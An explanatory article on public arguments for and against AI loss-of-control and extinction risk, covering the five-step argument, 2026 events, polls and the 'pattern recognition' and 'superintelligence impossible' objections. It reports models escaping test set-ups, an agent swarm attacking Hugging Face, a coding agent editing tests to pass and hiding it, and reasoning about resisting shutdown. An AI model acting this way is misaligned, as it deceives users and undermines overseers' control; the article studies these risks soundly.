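# Public objections to the fear that AI could end human control or human life

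## What the worry about AI is and how it is disputed in public

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do mental work, such as translating, programming or planning. Some of the scientists who build these systems think that more capable future systems could escape human control, and that everyone could die as a result. Many other scientists, along with commentators, company heads and politicians, think this fear is mistaken or at least greatly exaggerated. The two sides have argued in public since 2023, and the dispute reached the White House in September 2026.

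Most of the systems now in dispute are language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. A language model works as an agent when it takes many steps towards a goal and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor. The worry is more about agents than chatbots, because an agent's mistakes affect the world directly, without a person first reading them in a reply.

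### The terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The second part of that definition comes from philosophers such as Toby Ord, and it covers a collapse of civilisation without recovery or a dystopia without escape. In the AI debate people mostly mean extinction, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving the term for that. The paper found writers on both sides using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. This can lead people to treat an argument against extinction as proof that AI cannot do great and lasting harm, or to treat evidence of great harm as proof that extinction is likely.

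Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every mental task. Both terms describe what a system can do and don't imply that it is conscious or has feelings.

AI could lead to disaster in two main ways. One is misuse, in which people do the harm and AI makes it easier. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment with an AI system built to design medicines. When researchers reversed its purpose, it generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. This required neither AGI nor an AI with aims of its own. The other is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment is the more prominent concern in the research literature, and it usually presupposes AGI or superintelligence.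 A strong objection to one of these worries can be irrelevant to the other. For example, the objection that people can switch an AI system off addresses misalignment, but it does little about someone who wants to keep the system running to help them poison people.

Official documents now prefer the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, under which there is "no clear path to regaining control". The Singapore document also covers cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, so the line between misuse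 and misalignment is not sharp.

People can also lose control of AI without a struggle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction from Bengio's review between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing so. The films are all about the active kind. Even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a range of possible outcomes that includes dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity.

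In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who write about loss of control at length seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to quite simple software, and have been doing so for a long time. Chin and colleagues also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to get what people want from the world. They say writers often imply that the first leads to the second without showing how, a gap that sceptics could make more of.

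### The argument in five steps

Risk researchers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have developed the multi-step argument for active loss of control over two decades. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it roughly as follows.

1. People find it hard to specify what they want. Every instruction leaves something out, and a system that follows it to the letter can do damage nobody asked for. Russell's illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Developers can let a system interpret the intention behind a request, but they do so by granting it more autonomy, and that costs them some control.

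2. Most aims favour the same instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is one that serves almost any other goal, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. Suppose an agent would finish its task nine times in ten if it kept running, and never if somebody turned it off. A plan that makes the turning-off less likely then scores better by the agent's own measure, whatever the task is. Nothing here requires a fear of death. The same reasoning favours acquiring money and computing power, improving one's own abilities, and preventing anyone from changing one's goals, since an agent with new goals would no longer pursue the old ones.

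3. Capability may pass the human level, perhaps quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and that each round would speed up the next.

4. The system may then resist correction. Once people put AI to work on real problems, they will probably notice at some point that it is doing something other than what they meant. They will try to shut it down or alter its goals, and those are the two things that an agent with the instrumental goals above has reason to prevent.

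5. The failure may be final. A system far better than people at strategy, persuasion and finding weaknesses in other computers could foresee their attempts to regain control and block them. Engineers normally learn from accidents and try again. In this case there might be no second try.

People dispute every one of these steps, though not equally. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This objection challenges the start of the chain by arguing that such an intelligent system would surely understand what people meant. Risk researchers answer that a system could understand what people want without sharing their wishes, just as a fraudster can with a victim. Their answer shows that intelligence does not guarantee decency, but it leaves open whether ordinary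 training could produce a system that is both capable and decent.

The step about instrumental goals is sound for a machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve a fixed goal. Whether language models are or will become such machines is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore lists two separate conditions for loss of control. A system must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. Researchers now test for both, for instance by checking whether models resist shutdown or can copy themselves to other machines.

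People disagree about whether AI will become capable enough to outmatch the people overseeing it, and how fast. The argument for worry requires only that it does, not that it goes through Good's intelligence explosion. Slower progress would leave more time for repairs but would not remove the problem. According to the safety report published in February 2026, existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The report also noted that over the preceding year models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight, which made them harder to evaluate.

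The last step is probably the most speculative, because it infers what a superior mind could do merely from its being superior. The argument also needs a reason why everybody would die if nobody could regain control. The usual one is that a system would seek resources as a means to its other goals, and might put the land and energy people live off to other uses. That is a reason to think extinction is possible, but a rather weak one for calling it likely.

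Because the steps form a chain, small differences in the probability of each step can produce a large difference in the overall probability. A reader who thinks each of the five steps is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, the result is about 3 percent. Misuse and passive loss of control would add to these figures, since neither depends on this chain. This sensitivity may help explain why expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", according to the safety report. Surveys of AI researchers and studies of their disagreements also show this variation.

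### How the dispute became public

For years the worry that AI could end human control or human life was a matter for specialists. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. That month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, and so did academics, politicians and philanthropists with no products to sell. In June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned whether such worries deserved serious attention, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, later dismissed many of the predictions as speculative. Swoboda and colleagues note that people worried about AI had written books and papers, while their critics mostly made their case in interviews, blog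 posts and opinion pieces. This imbalance still affects the debate, and the popular objections therefore often exist only in short and careless versions.

A series of events in the summer of 2026 brought the dispute to a much larger public. Two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped the test set-ups meant to contain them and entered real computer systems without permission. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

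On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people in the industry believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10 percent, but added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Senator Bernie Sanders took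 up the warning and announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

Coxon denied in advance that the posts were a "marketing stunt", a charge sceptics have long made against warnings from inside the industry. A resignation is some evidence that a person means what he says, but not that he is right. A figure such as Hubinger's is a personal judgement and, unlike a flood forecast, is not based on a calculation.

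The company heads followed within days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth it.

On 13 September, President Donald Trump said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, but he was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). He was far harsher the next day. In a string of posts, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News,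 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). *Truth Social posts* (RTL Today, 2026) adds that Trump likened the fear to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with Trump and called the alarm excessive.

By November Trump had softened again. Asked on CBS's "60 Minutes" whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China, he said they could be managed and "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not leave the country far behind. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it remained unclear how strong a safeguard he would accept. This is a larger change than it sounds, because saying that the risks can be managed implies that they are not a hoax. The argument Trump kept throughout, that caution could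 let China get ahead, has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### What Americans think

Most adults did not share the president's September view. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

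Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25 percent had little concern or none. A larger share, 86 percent, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, so the public puts more weight on misuse than the research literature does.

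These numbers may overstate public worry. Both polls came out within weeks of the Coxon affair, when the subject was all over the news. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could also be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen. The trend is perhaps more informative than the level. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Democrats and Republicans already differ widely on how serious AI risks are in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called them very serious.

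### The objections

Objections to the fear fall into five groups. Some people say that AI is only pattern recognition, with no understanding or aims of its own, so the idea of instrumental goals does not apply to it. Others say that superintelligence is impossible, or so far off that worrying about it now is a waste of effort. A very common reply is that people could always stop a dangerous system, by unplugging it if necessary. Other critics don't address the five steps but object to the alarm itself, as a distraction from the harm AI already does or as a sales pitch for the companies that build it. Many people also appeal to history, arguing that earlier machines took people's jobs too, the displaced workers retrained, and the predicted catastrophes did not happen.

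## The claim that AI is only pattern recognition

The simplest objection to the fear is that AI is too ordinary to be dangerous. People say that AI unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it, and that a phone lock will not take over the world. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson made a similar point in a keynote talk that InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt* describes. He cited navigation apps as an example of AI already in everyday use and dismissed the idea of AI overlords.

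Other people say that AI is "just math". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in a widely read essay in June 2023. According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He described AI as "math – code – computers" that people build and own, and dismissed the thought that it might develop motives of its own as a "superstitious handwave".

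The most careful version of this claim concerns next-word prediction and appears in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The article reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer objects that these are separate abilities, and that joining them in a definition assumes what the book has to prove. Google Maps, for example, can predict how long a commute will take but cannot drive the car. The reviewer describes language models as "sophisticated pattern-matching engines" that predict the next piece of a text, and calls them "prediction without steering". Steering would require feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting on the world. This list is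 useful because one can check whether a given system has these features.

A public panel discussed the claim at length on 17 March 2026, at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* in New York. Tyson hosted, and Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the book's case. The other panellists were the statistician Cynthia Rush of Columbia University, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the computer scientists Chris Callison-Burch and Latanya Sweeney, and the AI scholar Kate Crawford.

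Rush said that ChatGPT uses a mathematical equation to map a question to an output. Because "it's still math at the bottom", she found it hard to see the system becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term. She also doubted that a bigger network with more data would ever start to pursue goals unless engineers added "outside scaffolding". Schmidt also thought the alarm depended on discoveries that nobody had made. He said that today's systems predict the next word, and that such a system "doesn't set its own objective function" because people set it.

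### How a phone recognises a face

The claim is right about face recognition, as a system built at Google shows. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes how a neural network turns a cropped picture of a face into a list of 128 numbers. The system then compares this list with a stored one by subtracting each number from its counterpart, squaring the differences and adding them up. The sum is the distance between the two faces, which runs from 0 for identical lists to 4 for opposite ones. If the distance is below a threshold, the system outputs "same person". Otherwise, it outputs "different person".

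Suppose a face is represented by three numbers instead of 128, and the owner's stored face is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new photo of the owner, taken in worse light, comes out as (0.8, 0.6, 0). The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and their squares add up to a distance of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08. A stranger's face comes out as (0.6, 0, 0.8). The differences are 0, 0.8 and 0.8, so the distance is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A threshold of 1.1, which separated all the sample pairs Schroff and colleagues used as an illustration, lets the owner in and keeps the stranger out.

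Nobody specifies what the numbers should stand for. During training, the network processes three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. If the other person's picture is not at least 0.2 further away than the matching one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal settings. In the example, the gap is 1.28 − 0.08 = 1.2, so the procedure would make no adjustment. Schroff and colleagues trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people.

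Apple's Face ID works in the same general way, with better sensors. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the camera projects thousands of invisible dots to map the depth of a face, and the phone turns that map into a mathematical representation and compares it with the stored data. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone at less than one in a million.

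A system that unlocks a phone by recognising a face gives one answer and then stops. It doesn't plan a second move, and it has no task that would go better if the phone stayed on, so the argument about instrumental goals doesn't apply to it. Training it on more faces could make it far more accurate but would not give it such a task or make it plan ahead.

A system that only recognizes patterns can still do harm through the people who rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed a false match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. Her case is a small example of people handing a decision to a machine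 because they trust it, not of a machine escaping control.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The website Mind Matters (2025) says face recognition relies on "essentially, the same technologies" as AI that writes text. This is true in that both are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the errors shrink. But developers train the two for different tasks and connect them to different systems.

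A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Suppose the text reads "The planet orbits the" and the network gives 60 percent to "sun", 30 percent to "star" and 10 percent to everything else. If the actual next word is "star", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.3, or about 1.2. If the network had given "star" 90 percent, the penalty would have been about 0.1. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. To write, the trained network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

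Callison-Burch told the museum audience that a network can learn in this way how to use language, facts about the world, some rudimentary common sense, and even some physics. But at this stage it only continues text. Someone who types a question may get three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Schmidt's and Reason's descriptions fit this stage well.

The next stage is training by reward, which is part of what Callison-Burch called post-training. In its older form, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can do the rating. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two above-average attempts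 and lowers the probability of those in the other six.

After this second stage, the model still produces one token at a time, but "prediction" is now a misleading word for what it does. In the first stage, the network predicted the next word in text that a person had written, and its prediction was right or wrong. The second stage has no such word to check against, and instead trains the model to favour whatever tends to succeed at the task, including methods nobody has written down.

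Developers then give the model tools. They write an ordinary program that checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as to open a file or search the web. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reads the result, writes its next request, and repeats this until it reports that it has finished. An agent repairing a piece of software might read an error message, open the relevant file, change a line, run the tests, find that one still fails, and try something else. Developers can also apply rewards to the whole sequence, so that training strengthens an early step that only helps thirty steps later.

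An agent like this has everything on Reason's list, at least in a weak form. The tool results give it feedback. The growing text serves as its memory, and it can also save notes to files. The tools let it act, and the task stays in the text from beginning to end. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that "AIs do not just respond to user queries; they do stuff." Even to answer a question in a browser, an AI sometimes has to draw up a research plan, carry it out, deal with errors and write up the results.

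Reason's reviewer acknowledges that companies build agents, but argues that the parts which set goals, plan and execute rely on traditional techniques that engineers understand. This isn't true of the planning. Engineers do understand the loop, the tools and the permissions in these agents, which they write by hand, but those parts do the least thinking. The model produces the plan as text, and its ability to plan comes from training.

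Rush was right that a network needs scaffolding before it can pursue anything. Without it, a language model does nothing until somebody sends it text. But scaffolding is far easier to write than a network is to train, and companies supply it because customers want agents. Her point accurately describes how agents come about, but it is no reason to expect that people won't build them. An agent's persistence does currently depend on a program that people run, which matters for whether they could stop the agent.

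Yudkowsky and Soares reply differently to Reason's point, in an argument the review takes from the book's online supplement. They say that prediction and steering blend together because a system sometimes has to run experiments to predict well. This reply is weak because, as the reviewer says, it shows only that a system that cannot act will fail at some predictions. The better answer is that developers deliberately train and equip the systems to steer.

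### Who sets the goal

Schmidt's remark that people set the system's goals is mostly correct, but it doesn't answer the argument for worry. The reasoning about instrumental goals applies to any goal, including one a user just typed in. The danger depends on whether the system ends up pursuing what the person meant.

One panellist gave an everyday example of an AI system not doing what its user wanted. When users ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. If asked whether that was what the user wanted, it agrees that it was not. If told to try again, it may edit the tests again and hide the change a little better. (The American Museum of Natural History transcript attributes this story to Schmidt, but he then argues against it, so the label is probably a mistake.) Schmidt replied that the system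 will do all the steps if it is told that it has to, and Soares answered that it sometimes will.

Training by reward can explain such behaviour without any malice. If an attempt that weakened the tests got the same reward as one that solved the problem, training strengthened both. Schmidt's remedy will often work, but only against shortcuts that the user has thought of. However, the panellist told an anecdote and did not say how often this happens. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from resisting the agent's owners. The story shows that reward can produce aims nobody asked for, but not how far this can go.

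### From simple parts to harmless wholes

"Just math" is a different sort of argument, because people who make it infer the system's safety from the nature of its parts, regardless of what it can do. A panellist at the museum answered that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill you, "but that doesn't mean that tigers are fake".

The comparison is fair. Cats and tigers are made of the same chemicals, so the chemistry can't be what makes the cat safe. Similarly, a face recogniser and a programming agent both consist of multiplications and additions, as would a superintelligence if anyone built one with present methods, so nobody can use that description to work out which of them is dangerous. Tyson had touched on the same point earlier in the evening, when he compared the statistics underlying AI with the firing of neurons underlying the human mind. But we know tigers exist because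 people have met them, whereas nobody has met a superintelligence, and the comparison gives no reason to think that one is coming.

Andreessen also says that evolution prepared animals for a struggle to survive and that AI has no such history. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would hunger for power or fear death, but it gives little reason to think AI will have no harmful aims. Training by reward, like evolution, selects for whatever succeeds, and staying in operation can help an agent achieve its goals even if it has no instinct to survive.

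Rush gave a more interesting defence of the mathematical view when the panel discussed interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a neural network. In her opinion there is "no mind there", and people already know exactly what is happening because they can write the equation down. It would fill a stack of paper a mile high, and she thinks the only difficulty is explaining it in human terms.

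Rush's description is accurate and supports the worry at least as much as it supports her calm. The danger depends little on whether the system has a mind, but it does depend on the mile of paper. Mathematics would be reassuring if it let engineers predict what the system will do, as it does with a bridge, but having the equation is not enough for that. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, fit on a line or two and have been in use since the nineteenth century. Yet until 2026 nobody could prove whether a smooth flow obeying them can reach infinite speed. People can compute a language model's output for any given text, but they have no general way to predict what it will do across all the texts it might be given.

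### Must a good predictor understand?

Mind Matters (2025) is sceptical about how much a system can learn by prediction alone. According to its article on how AI handles words, a language model works with tokens, which mean nothing by themselves, and learns which of them go together. The model never captures meaning "as we understand it", but the relationships it does capture come close enough to be useful.

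A panellist at the museum took the opposite view, using the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars night after night in the sixteenth century. Brahe could write each entry by looking at the sky. A machine that must predict the next entry can't see the sky, so it has to find the regularity behind the entries, which Brahe never found and Johannes Kepler later discovered. Training a machine to predict what people wrote therefore does not limit it to what they knew, and may require it to work out things they didn't know.

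In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict the motion of planets had found Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, the force on a planet is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round a sun and trained a network of the type used in language models to predict the next positions. It scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then gave the network some examples of correct forces, had it predict others, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formulas were nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one of them, the force was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass and did not depend on distance.

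Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predicted legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board on which the same moves were also legal. The network had tracked only enough of the board to get the next move right. This is the best evidence for the pattern-recognition claim, stronger than anything its popular defenders cite.

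Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that what the network learns depends heavily on how it is trained. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. When it could use the last 100 positions, the network came to represent orbits as Kepler did, capturing the size and shape of each planet's ellipse almost exactly. When it could use only the last two, it represented Newton's gravitational force just as precisely. Two positions are enough because Newton's laws give the next position from the present one and the one before.

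So the panellist was half right. A predictor can find Kepler's ellipses, but it doesn't have to find the deeper law to predict well. The network with Kepler's ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one with Newton's force, so good prediction alone would not have favoured Newton. Liu and colleagues could read the force off the network's internal numbers because they knew what to look for; the network itself never output a law. Both teams also used fairly small networks trained only to predict, without the reward training that goes into an agent, so their results apply more to the first stage of building a language model than to the finished product.

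### The mathematics of 2026

Sceptics used to be quite precise about what AI lacked. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, appeared soon after an AI system had beaten the world champion at the board game Go. It granted that machines had made great progress, but almost only where people had labelled large amounts of data, and only in narrow tasks such as image recognition. It said that general learning with complex reasoning was still out of reach, and called the chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future "exceedingly small". The AI researcher Scott Fahlman made the same diagnosis in a survey reported in MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* He wrote that the exciting advances were in recognising patterns and structures, not in more advanced planning. He thought a takeover by AI was impossible with anything likely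 to appear in the next couple of decades.

These reasons were sensible when people gave them. Next-word prediction then removed the need for labels, because the right answer is already in the text. In 2026, AI systems did a great deal of complex reasoning.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about how original the agents were, not whether they could carry out a long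 and difficult proof.

In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind a large part of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes about a million attempts for 20 switches and about a trillion for 40. Under the hypothesis, every method must show this kind of exponential growth in the hardest cases. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof on 26 October, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core method with no human input. A system that only echoed its training text would have been unlikely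 to produce this, since so many published results assumed the hypothesis was true.

These successes were part of a broader jump in the number of problems solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by LessWrong forum user djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. Mentions are a rough measure of importance, but no plausible change in the ranking would make a jump of this size disappear. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI had not mainly solved problems that a single counterexample could settle.

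Even if all this is pattern recognition, it is enough to solve problems that the best mathematicians could not solve for decades, so describing AI as "only" pattern recognition is no longer reassuring. Every step of a computer-checked proof is also valid whether or not the system that wrote it understands anything, so people can accept the proof without settling the dispute about meaning.

AI's skill in mathematics shows that it can carry through very long chains of reasoning and discover things nobody knew. A system would need both abilities to outwit its overseers, but having them doesn't show that AI has any tendency to use them against people. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were doing the job OpenAI had given them.

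Excellence at one kind of task does not imply excellence at others. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) points out that calculators are faster at arithmetic than any human, and that few people call them an existential risk. An AI could likewise be the best mathematician in the world and still be poor at persuading a suspicious official. Mathematics is unusually well suited to training by reward, because a computer can check a proof quickly and exactly. It cannot check in the same way whether a political plan was wise or a negotiation went as well as it could have. Mathematics also has no opponent who changes the problem halfway through.

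Breaking into computers is closer to mathematics in this respect. An attempt either works or fails, the result can be checked automatically, and a developer can reward success. It also bears directly on loss of control, because a system could use it to escape from where people put it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are therefore better evidence about danger than any theorem, even though the theorems are the greater intellectual achievement.

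### Tasks that stop counting as AI

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. People tend to stop calling a task AI once computers do it well, which is known as the AI effect. At the museum, Tyson remembered being amazed by Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and remarked that no one talks about it as AI today. InformationWeek's *Neil deGrasse Tyson on Calling Out Bad Data and Appreciating AI* reports an earlier conversation in which he asked why nobody calls ordinary time-saving computing AI. He also reminded his listeners that they had not expected the world to end when a computer won at chess.

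Tyson means this as a comfort, and it partly is, because people did absorb those advances without disaster. But if people dismiss every task as mere computation once it is solved, the claim that AI is only pattern recognition can never be wrong, and AI will look harmless at every level of ability, including a dangerous one. Recognising a face in any light and from any angle, for example, was a hard research problem for decades, and it became a trivial example only after researchers had solved it. Reason's review avoids this problem by naming what a system would need in order to steer, and older sceptics did the same when they named complex reasoning and planning. Their version of the claim can be shown to be false, and most of it has turned out false for the agents of 2026.

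## The claim that superintelligence is impossible or far off

Someone can accept that AI agents plan, write software and prove theorems, and still doubt that any machine will outthink people in general. Some doubters say the idea of superintelligence makes no sense. Others point out that nobody has seen a machine improve itself without limit, and some expect AI to spread through society about as slowly as electricity did. People often confuse the claim that superintelligence is impossible with the claim that it is far off, but only the first would remove the danger.

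### Intelligence as many abilities

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, made the best-known case against the idea of superintelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and Kelly thinks this is because no such ranking exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also objected to treating intelligence as a substance that a machine could have more and more of.

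Critics such as Kelly are right that intelligence has no single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that nobody can reduce general intelligence to one number without making arbitrary choices, and that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. But some comparisons don't need a single scale. Suppose a tester scores three abilities from 0 to 10 and a person gets 6, 5 and 7. Whether a machine with 9, 9 and 3 is smarter depends on how much weight the third ability gets, so Kelly's objection holds. A machine with 9, 9 and 8 comes out ahead under any weighting. Superintelligence, as usually defined, is close to this second case.

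The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, makes the same reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It recalls a parody paper that "proved" no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size, like intelligence, has no single measure. It is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is.

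Kelly's more serious argument is that nobody could build the machine with 9, 9 and 8, because engineers always face trade-offs and a device that does everything does nothing especially well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that this confuses the limits of evolved brains with limits on intelligence in general. Trade-offs force a choice when resources are fixed. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, but a company can give an AI system more computing power and improve several abilities at once. Kelly also concedes that machines as a class already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine does all three. This weakens his case, because a company can run thousands of AI systems with different strengths, and people could lose control of them as a group.

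He also argues that intelligence must be finite because everything physical is, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. They could be, but his argument gives no reason to think so. The AI Futures Project compares this to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. The project's own evidence that humans are below the limit is also weak. It cites geniuses whom later geniuses surpassed, but a commenter on its post replied that human records in sport and thought seem to be levelling off. Chess is better evidence, because computers far surpassed the best human players at a game to which people had devoted their lives.

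The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter by the writer Erik Hoel, sides with Kelly and cites the science-fiction author Ted Chiang on whether intelligence can increase itself. Chiang observes that many people have an IQ of 130 and a few have 160, yet none of them has been able to raise another person's from 70 to 100. Hoel finds this argument rather simplistic. People can't rewire a brain, but engineers can redesign and retrain a neural network, and they do it several times a year. Whether AI can increase its own intelligence depends on how much of that work it can take over.

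### Self-improvement before 2026

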